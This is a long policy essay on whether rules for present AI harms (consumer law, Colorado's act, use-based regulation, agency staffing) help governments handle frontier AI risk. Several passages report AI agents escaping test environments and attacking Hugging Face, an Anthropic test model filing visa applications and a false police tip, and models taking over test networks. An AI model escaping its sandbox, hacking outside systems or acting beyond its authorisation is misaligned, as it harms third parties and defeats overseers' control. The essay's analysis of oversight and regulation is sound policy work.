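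Deception would be difficult to prove. An omission can deceive, and selling a product may imply that it is reasonably safe to use, but a developer could warn its customers that the model is good at hacking. That warning would help protect the developer against a deception claim, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that a customer attacked with the model.

California's SB 53 slightly strengthens the FTC's position, because a large developer that ignores the safety framework it had to publish may be deceiving the public. Here a frontier law has helped consumer-protection agencies, which is the reverse of the proposed stepping-stone effect. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

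Unfairness is more promising, because the statute covers a practice that is "likely to cause" injury. The victims also need not be the company's customers. In 2021 the FTC banned SpyFone, which sold software for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business. The victims were the phones' owners, who had never dealt with the company. The customers of a bank that a frontier model attacked would be in a similar position, and they could hardly have avoided the harm.

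The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, shows why the word "likely" is a problem. A file with details of about 9,300 people had become available on a file-sharing network, but the FTC had no evidence that anyone had misused it. The agency argued that a practice could be unfair even if the chance of injury was low, as long as the possible injury was large. In 2016 a federal appeals court temporarily suspended the FTC's order and doubted this reading, because in ordinary English something with a low probability is not "likely".

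The disagreement would be decisive for catastrophic risk. If releasing a model carried a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $1 million, and the release might be unfair under the FTC's argument in LabMD. It probably would not be unfair under the court's reading, because 999 times out of 1,000 nothing would happen. An agency would also struggle to defend the one in 1,000 figure, for the reasons that led Tokson to recommend choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The unfairness test also requires the FTC to weigh injuries against benefits, and a frontier model's benefits are large and easy to demonstrate.

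In 2018 the appeals court left this question open but threw out the order for being too vague. The FTC had told LabMD to adopt a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. An order that told a developer to make its models reasonably safe would have the same defect. To write a better one, the FTC would need to know which safeguards work, including how to isolate a test environment from the internet.

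The FTC could stop a frontier developer only if it persuaded a court that injury was likely and could say precisely what the company should do differently. Existing precedent is little help to the agency if the danger is remote but enormous.

### Acting before release

The FTC doesn't license products, and developers don't have to tell it about new models. But the agency can ask a federal judge for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so in principle it could block a release.

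In practice, the FTC would have to find out in time to act. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in safety tests. If the company had decided to go ahead, the FTC might have learned of those results only from a whistleblower, or from documents that arrived months later. It would then have had to show a judge, perhaps within days, that the company was about to break the law. Under a licensing system like the one Arbel and colleagues propose, the developer would have to make its case first.

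Consumer law is harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally, because no consumer buys them and the company may never have said anything about them. The attack on Hugging Face makes it easier to argue that internal testing can injure outsiders. A public-interest law group has sued OpenAI over the attack, calling the company's conduct an "unfair business practice". If that argument succeeded, it might extend consumer law to a stage of development that most use-based rules miss, although this case relies on an attack that had already happened.

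Regulators can act much faster when they don't have to go to court first, as Italy has shown. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI's processing of Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

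In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome later annulled the fine, so the quick, temporary measure achieved more. OpenAI's changes improved ChatGPT's privacy protections but did not make it any less able to help an attacker. The temporary measure has the same limitation as the American deletion orders, since a data-protection authority can act on how a model uses personal data but has no obvious grounds to act on how well it can hack.

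### How easily the precedents can change

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, among other things. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. That December, the FTC issued an order barring Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner but not yet chair, had voted against bringing the case. A year later, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. President Trump had told the agency in his AI plan to look for such orders.

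There is a reasonable argument for the reversal, because the FTC had not shown that any particular review misled anyone, and people can misuse almost any writing tool. But the same reasoning could make it harder to use the unfairness power against catastrophic misuse. If the FTC can't act against a review generator just because customers could use it to deceive shoppers, it is hard to see why it could act against a frontier model because criminals could use it to attack a hospital. The agency could reply that the attack would be a far graver injury, but that raises the dispute over LabMD again. A later commission could also revive the older view as easily as this one dropped it.

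Commissioners can also redirect the FTC's power over deceptive practices. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The agency reasons that consumers expect objective and accurate answers, so a company that secretly pursues something else may be deceiving them. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the notice, following an executive order from President Trump.

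The proposal also targets Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which legislators passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI. According to the FTC, that law appears to force companies to alter their models' output, and federal law overrides it to the extent that the two conflict. If the FTC is right, a federal power over deception could weaken a state law against discrimination, although advocates of the stepping-stone approach tend to assume that rules on present harms accumulate.

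Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, have asked the agency to withdraw the proposal (*Comments*, 2026). They argue that a language model has no neutral version for a developer to depart from, because developers make choices about data and behaviour at every stage. They regard those choices as speech protected by the First Amendment, and compare the proposal to a federal agency policing newspapers for accuracy. The groups also say that the FTC has no authority to override state AI laws in this way, and that such a vague statement would let officials put informal pressure on companies. They warn that a future commission could use the same reasoning against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science.

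The groups accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' data practices, marketing claims and statements about security. Most of what the agency demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic in October falls within that authority. But if judges accept the groups' argument that a developer's choices about what a model says are protected speech, the states suing will find it harder to win an order that changes how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. An order to keep agents inside their test environment would be easier to defend, because breaking into another company's servers is not speech.

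## Do agencies gain expertise in time, and keep it?

A court will enforce an order against a developer only if the order is precise, so an agency that wants a developer to keep its AI agents inside a test environment needs staff who understand how those agents get out. In 2023 hardly any government had such staff. Ian Hogarth, an investor who led Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote that year that his department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

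Hogarth recruited mainly from AI companies and universities, although the same department already housed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had published a long review of bias in algorithmic decisions in 2020. If work on present harms produced expertise in frontier models, the centre is one of the first places to look for it. Hogarth's taskforce became AISI, the institute behind the network tests. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

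The American record is more mixed. The government set up its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specializes in measurement. NIST already had experience running fair tests and publishing unwelcome results. In 2019 it tested face-recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. But CAISI still had to hire outsiders who knew frontier models, such as Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became its first head of AI safety.

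The European Union's AI Office grew out of the part of the European Commission that drafted the AI Act, so its lawyers knew the rules for AI in hiring and medical devices well. But the office too had to recruit technical specialists to deal with general-purpose models.

Two American bodies started working on AI entirely because of present harms. The FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023 to help its lawyers with cases on privacy and deception, among other things. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, created an office for vehicle automation the same year. The table compares all five bodies, using figures from different years.

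| Body | Size | Power over frontier developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Office of Technology | About a dozen technologists at launch | The FTC's demands, lawsuits and orders | Technical help with cases; a study of large investments in AI developers |
| NHTSA's automation office | About seven people in early 2025 | None, unless they make driving systems | Crash data, investigations and recalls |
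| AISI | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Tests of more than 30 models; free testing software; simulated networks |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 | Since August 2026, it can demand information, test models and impose fines | A code of practice for developers of general-purpose models |

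The two institutes that know most about frontier models have no power to compel anyone. The FTC can demand a great deal of information but has few people who could judge it. It learned little about dangerous abilities from its study of AI investments, which covered OpenAI and Anthropic but was about competition. Only the AI Office has both technical staff and legal powers over these developers, and it has held those powers for four months.

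This division suggests that legal powers carry over more easily than expertise. A demand for documents works much the same way whether the subject is a weight-loss app or an escaped AI agent, but an engineer who understands driver-assistance systems has to learn a good deal before judging whether a model can take over a network. General skills, such as designing a test or noticing that a company has reported selectively, probably do transfer. CAISI's origins are some evidence of that, though it is hard to separate the effect of the agency's experience with bias from that of its much longer experience measuring other things.

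### Whom the White House called on

In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from their tests, and the federal government had to decide which of its institutions should respond. It had already made one decision in June, when an executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models (Federal Register, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

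On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, in training and in use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems. A second internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board hears from all three groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

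This arrangement is close to how listed companies check their accounts. The accord seems to draw more on financial regulation than on any earlier rule on AI.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

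Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The charter, quoted in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), requires the Force to plan for threats to society from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Its recommendations are to include how agencies can respond better under their existing powers.

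*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day term. The Force must therefore finish by about 12 February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models and accountability for them. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

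By then the Force's leaders had already said, on 9 October, that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". They did not say what would happen to a company that refused, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody had processed them. Philadelphia police also received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model.

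On its face, the demand is much broader than California's SB 53. A false visa application injures nobody and doesn't noticeably raise the risk of a catastrophe, so a developer would have no duty to report it under SB 53. But SB 53 carries penalties, while the Force has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The visa applications also show how much the government depends on companies for information. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, more than four months after the first application, and the department that had received the forms learned from the company what they were.

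The Force can make up for some of this by drawing on other parts of government and on industry. Michael, who is building the system through which companies will report breaches and hacks, has threatened to use executive powers such as export controls against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Clayton and the national cyber director are running a working group on the accord. Clayton may also let the industry set up an organisation to write and police its own safety standards, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have had a similar body since the 1930s.

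The Force's leaders include the chair of the FTC, an institution built on present harms. He brings powers that the Force otherwise lacks, and he was already using them to investigate two of the companies that signed the accord. This supports the stepping-stone claim, but only as it applies to powers. For the rest, the White House turned to intelligence, defence and cybersecurity officials, and the model for the Force's safeguards came from finance. None of the four leaders came from the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, although CAISI had tested more unreleased models than any other part of the government is known to have tested.

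A president who sees AI as a contest with China would put his intelligence director in charge no matter how good his consumer regulators were. The Force's membership is therefore better evidence of how the White House sees the problem than of which agency is most competent.

### The newest experts left first

Expertise helps only if the government still has it when it is needed. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing federal employees who were still on probation, most of whom had been in their jobs for less than a year or two. They were the easiest to dismiss because they had the weakest legal protection. An agency that had only recently started hiring AI specialists was bound to lose some of them.

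NHTSA's automation office lost about three of its seven people. Buyouts then reduced the whole agency from roughly 770 staff to about 555 by mid-2025. The cuts came while the agency was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was leading the government's cost-cutting effort. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May of that year that he planned to cut his agency's staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

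The cuts weaken one argument for the stepping stone, which is that an office with everyday work, such as investigating crashes, will have a constituency to defend it between emergencies. NHTSA's office had plenty of everyday work and still lost nearly half its staff in a week. But the cuts don't show that expertise in present harms is especially fragile, because they reached most of the federal government, including the agency that houses CAISI.

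CAISI survived, but its purpose changed. In June 2025 the administration took "safety" out of its name and gave it more work on national security and competition with China. By June 2026 it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation on a programme that funds AI research for national security (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). Britain's AISI also survived a change of government and a change of name. Both institutes kept their political support by tying their work to security, which moved them further from present harms.

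The American government soon needed technologists again, and in December 2025 it announced the Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 of them for two-year terms. The June 2026 order required the personnel office to expand the scheme's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists. These recruits will bring recent knowledge, which is valuable in this field, but they will take it with them when their terms end in 2028.

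Hiring permanent staff may not be the best way for agencies to get AI expertise. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that a federal agency could not afford to keep hundreds of AI specialists at salaries competitive with the private sector, and that federal pay limits would probably prevent it from offering them. Because models change so quickly, the people with the most current knowledge usually work at AI companies. The institute therefore wants ways to bring outside experts into government for short periods during a crisis, when days matter and ordinary federal hiring takes months.

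If this is right, it is a problem for the stepping-stone claim as well as for staffing, because the claim depends on expertise accumulating. An official who learned to test chatbots in 2023 and then spent three years on hiring tools would know little about AI agents that navigate a network on their own.

### Colorado's act and the federal campaign against state laws

Laws can disappear too. Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI discrimination in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

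They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed the act to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. The next month Colorado's legislators replaced the act with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mostly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision and to give them a way to challenge it.

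Two and a half years after Colorado passed its AI act, the state has not enforced it. There is no case law, there have been no audits, and no investigators have learned about AI by enforcing the act. Some legislators and lawyers in the attorney general's office know more about AI than they did, but the gain in expertise is small.

The episode is also some evidence against the lock-in objection, since Colorado rewrote its law before anyone had to obey it. But entrenchment may begin only once companies have spent money on compliance, in which case an act that never took effect can't show whether it happens.

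Federal officials have tried to block such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December Congress left a similar ban out of its annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states, and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides those laws. The FTC responded with a proposed policy statement in July 2026.

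An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and the states have kept legislating. Illinois enacted its frontier law in the same month as the FTC's proposal, and California followed with its two laws on auditors in September. The federal campaign has had more success against a law on discrimination than against laws on catastrophic risk. We would expect the opposite if rules on familiar harms were the politically easier place to begin, as the stepping-stone claim assumes.

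### Eight months of progress

Even a law that survives may arrive late. These are the dates for three that did:

| Law | Proposed | Passed | Enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audits | February 2020 | November 2021 | July 2023 | 3 years 4 months |
| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

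The last column understates California's effort, because its legislators had spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction, the state took almost two years. The European figure also needs qualifying, because the first draft of the AI Act barely dealt with general-purpose models and negotiators added most of those rules later. Calling all three "enforceable" is generous, given how little New York did once its law took effect.

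AISI's results show how much models can improve in less time than any of these laws took. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on the institute's smaller test network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were doing original security research while breaking into the institute's hardest network. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

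If a legislature had started work on the day of the April result and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, its law would still be four months from taking effect.

That comparison is a little unfair to legislatures, since a law doesn't need rewriting whenever a model improves. SB 53 applied to GPT-6.2 Astra without any amendment. Details do go out of date, such as a list of dangerous tasks or a particular test. Two models now beat AISI's own hardest network every time, so the institute can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is better. It will have to build a harder one, preferably with a security team defending it.

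But AISI kept pace as no legislature could, publishing its results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A body of about a hundred specialists with good access can evidently follow the technology month by month. AISI could not, however, have delayed the release if the results had been alarming.

### Preparing before the need is clear

If skilled staff are hard to find and laws are slow to pass, governments could prepare both before they know exactly what they will face. Winter and Bullock recommend this in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI might transform society within about ten years, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that institutions take a long time to build. They conclude that governments should "prepare to regulate" and leave most decisions about what to regulate until later.

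Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, share what they learn with allies, and build the capacity to test models before release. They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions without returning to the legislature. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies. That seems optimistic, because the measures include mandatory government testing, and a developer racing its competitors would not consider a delayed release negligible.

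The proposal in *Radical Optionality* is more an alternative to the stepping-stone approach than an argument for it. A government that can pay directly for people who understand frontier models, as Britain did, has less reason to hope that regulating hiring tools will produce them. The stepping-stone approach still has the advantage that voters can see present harms. A legislature may be reluctant to fund an office for dangers that haven't happened, although Britain did fund one. *Radical Optionality* doesn't settle how to protect that expertise once a government has it, and the American cuts of 2025 show that a new administration can undo years of hiring in a few weeks.

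Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a different response to the delay in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Legislators would pass strict rules in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and that relax if progress slows. If a 2025 law had required a developer to get a licence once any of its models could take over AISI's smaller network unaided, the duty would have begun in April 2026, without anyone having to negotiate a bill during a scare.

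The trigger then depends on the measurement, and a company facing a costly duty would contest the result, often with some grounds. AISI's December tests, for example, included no defenders, which was reasonable for research, but lawyers could argue about it for a year. A trigger also needs a tester with a legal right to examine the model before release, and neither AISI nor CAISI has that right. A milestone in hacking would not catch a model that was dangerous in biology, so legislators would have to guess in advance which abilities matter.

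Companies already use a voluntary version of this idea. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyber ability, and AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at that level. But OpenAI writes the framework itself and can change it.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for the leading companies to slow down so that people could evaluate new models properly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, proposes legislation to do this. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit them to outside testing, with some evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the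 next one.

The waiting period applies when a company starts to use a model internally, not when it sells the model, so it covers a gap in most of the laws discussed so far. It would also give testers more time. The June executive order encourages 30 days of access before release, but a body that must first build a suitable test could easily need longer. If evaluators are to work inside every frontier company while others test models and review training plans, a government would need many more specialists than any now employs, and most such specialists currently work for the companies.

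Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Ferguson similarly complained that AI companies want a "moat" against smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a company that helps to design the tests may favour dangers it already knows how to handle. Clayton rejected a slowdown for a different reason, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

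The strength of the regulatory capture charge depends on whom the rules would cover. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly delay the few companies that have them, including Anthropic, and would let competitors catch up. Legislators could also exempt small companies, as California and Illinois did for their heaviest requirements.

The charge applies at least as well to the arrangement Sacks welcomed. Under the White House accord, the six companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards, choose their own auditors, and may get their own organisation to police the results. A government without its own experts would have trouble telling whether those standards, or Amodei's, were any good.

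## Why might use-based rules fit general-purpose models badly and persist?

An agency whose powers begin only when someone uses software to hire people or approve loans may never get to examine a frontier model, even if it has excellent engineers. The lock-in objection is that such use-based rules fit general-purpose models badly and are hard to change. The objection depends on both claims, because legislators could soon fix a bad rule that was easy to change.

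### Three problems with waiting for a use

A use-based rule suits a program built to rank job applicants, because its developer knows what it is for and can test it for that use. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will do with it, and legislators can't list uses that nobody has thought of.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first fully explained why this matters for severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought sector-specific rules were worth having but would miss some of the most serious dangers.

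The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that a model can acquire a dangerous ability in training without anyone noticing, or gain one later when users find a better way to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Developers can't test for everything. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards can fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and nobody can design a specific safeguard against an ability they don't know about.

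The "proliferation problem" is that other people can copy, steal or download a model. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a model than could have built it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted the weights publicly.

If this is right, a use-based law puts its duties on the wrong people at the wrong time. A criminal who has downloaded a model will not write the impact assessment that a bank will write when it uses the same model to assess loans.

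### What has happened since 2023

The claim about surprise has held up in part. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to models that had suddenly become able to do some kinds of arithmetic or unscramble words, and acknowledged that sceptics doubted whether such jumps were real. A calculation shows how a jump can come from steady progress. AISI's smaller test network takes 32 steps to conquer. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability p^32:

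| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A tester who measured the separate steps of an attack might have foreseen a danger that would surprise someone who saw only completed attacks. The abilities may therefore be less unpredictable than the 2023 paper suggested, provided that someone measures them, but a law about hiring gives nobody a reason to do so.

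Models have also spread faster than Anderljung and colleagues expected. They wrote that other developers commonly matched a new result within one or two years. By 2026, critics of their approach said publicly available models trailed the best ones by a few months at most.

The attack on Hugging Face supports their conclusion for a reason they did not emphasise. The three problems mostly involve outsiders getting hold of a model, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before there was a product or a customer. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the risks of frontier models are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

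The catastrophe has not happened despite three more years of stronger models and published weights, but such a short period is weak evidence of safety.

### The case for regulating uses

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend focusing on how AI is used in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a request for a persuasive email to an accountant looks the same whether the user wants to sell software or steal a password.

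They infer that safeguards inside a model will block either too much or too little. *AI safety is not a model property* makes the same point in terms of false positives and false negatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests for a persuasive email come from criminals, and that a filter blocks 90% of those requests and 1% of the honest ones. It would block 90 criminal requests and 9,999 honest ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be honest.

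A company that deploys a model knows much more than the developer does about the context of its use. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) observed that a developer can't guarantee that a language model will be fair when one customer uses it to grade essays and another to search legal documents. He wanted developers to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training, to any company that planned to use it in a high-risk field such as hiring or medicine. That company could then test the model thoroughly and take full legal responsibility. Engler conceded that his plan would not address harassment, fake images and other misuse by the public, and would probably make such misuse slightly worse because more people would have the models.

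Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against deliberate misuse at the points of attack. Email filters and secure browsers stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message, and suppliers can screen orders for the materials of a biological weapon. Restricting models would take useful tools away from honest people, including defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. If everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw could also affect everyone. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise considers a serious attempt to restrict dangerous models ineffective and damaging to freedom.

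This doesn't support laws like Texas's HB 1709, because better security in hospitals doesn't depend on anyone writing an impact assessment for hiring software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against labelling a whole field such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", since it can include tasks as different as reading text on a scanned form and rejecting an applicant. They add that regulation can fix categories too early, which is similar to the lock-in objection.

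Use-based rules can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment under HB 1709, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

### Where the two sides disagree

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view that risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when a company develops it, so society can intervene at many points. The attack on Hugging Face is an awkward case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with network access is itself a deployment, and that the remedy, a better-sealed test environment, lies outside the model. This is reasonable, but it means that the law has to reach a developer before there is a product. They also wrote that controlling AI without first aligning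 it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but the escapes of 2026 count against that.

*AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argued that AI differs from them because dangerous abilities can emerge without its developers' knowledge, and that this could justify extraordinary government action.

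In their 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it applies before anyone has shown harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. If ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is right that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using criteria it hasn't specified, this practice would meet all three tests. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear weapons controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, while AI has no such bottleneck. They also note that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

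Both sides rely on the fact that dangerous abilities spread quickly. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that governments must act before release, because afterwards it is too late, while Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions delay the spread by only a few months, so governments should concentrate on defences. But Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that early warning can help defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected, and that governments have done little about it. A few months' delay is therefore more useful than their argument suggests, though only if someone uses the time to improve that protection.

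They acknowledge limits to their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless the pattern breaks, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) list alignment as one defence among several and call society's resilience the most neglected. Bommasani was the first author of the California report that preceded SB 53, so people on this side of the debate have helped to shape a frontier law.

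The defence works for hiring, where a responsible company stands between the model and the person it might harm. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, where the person who knows the context is the attacker.

### How a rule becomes hard to replace

The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) how early choices can outlast the reasons for them. He illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Neither colour has an advantage at the start, but if the first draw is red, red will hold the majority in the long run three times out of four. If the first three draws are red, that rises to about 94% of the time.

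Pierson borrowed from the economist Brian Arthur four reasons why early choices can become hard to reverse in practice: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four could apply to AI rules.

Set-up costs are what a company spends to start complying with a law, such as the cost of creating a compliance department. For example, an existing law might cost a company $5 million to prepare for and $1 million a year after that, while an alternative that protects the public equally well would cost $3 million and then $0.8 million a year. Over ten years the existing law costs $15 million and the alternative $11 million, so the company would initially prefer the alternative. Once it has spent the first $5 million, however, keeping the existing law costs another $10 million and switching costs $11 million, so the company will lobby to keep a law it would initially have opposed.

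People also build skills around a rule. Auditors who have calculated impact ratios for five years do it quickly and well, and a new law aimed at frontier models would make that skill less valuable. They and the lawyers who advise employers therefore have a reason to defend the old rule.

A legal definition is hard for one state to change alone once others rely on it. Technical standards and contracts use a law's definitions, and other states copy them, as New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists several terms for the most advanced systems, including "dual-use foundation models" in a 2023 American executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in Europe. These terms differ in meaning, and a company that has organised its testing around one of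 them will resist a state that prefers another.

If companies expect a list of regulated uses to last, they train staff and buy software to fit it, which also makes the list more likely to last.

Pierson thinks that poorly suited arrangements persist more easily in politics than in markets. A dissatisfied customer can change supplier, but nobody can opt out of a statute, and those in power can write rules that weaken their opponents. Federal preemption, which overrides state laws, could have that effect. In March 2026, the Trump administration followed its executive order against state AI laws with a framework asking Congress to legislate (Hoover Institution, 2026). If Congress passed a use-based law that also barred states from regulating models, no state could test whether regulating models worked better.

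However, path dependence can also preserve good rules. The stepping-stone claim depends on it too, since an agency that each new government could easily dismantle would have nothing to carry over to governing catastrophic risks. The two claims differ on whether what persists will be a useful power, such as the right to demand a developer's records, or an obstacle, such as a list of uses that limits what the agency may examine.

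### An institution's first purpose

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applied Pierson's idea to new bodies for governing AI. She expected the first ones to "constrain or catalyse" whatever came later, because institutions are hard to change once they exist. She also noted that governments often respond to an unexpected crisis with existing bodies and legal texts, which can be quicker than creating new ones.

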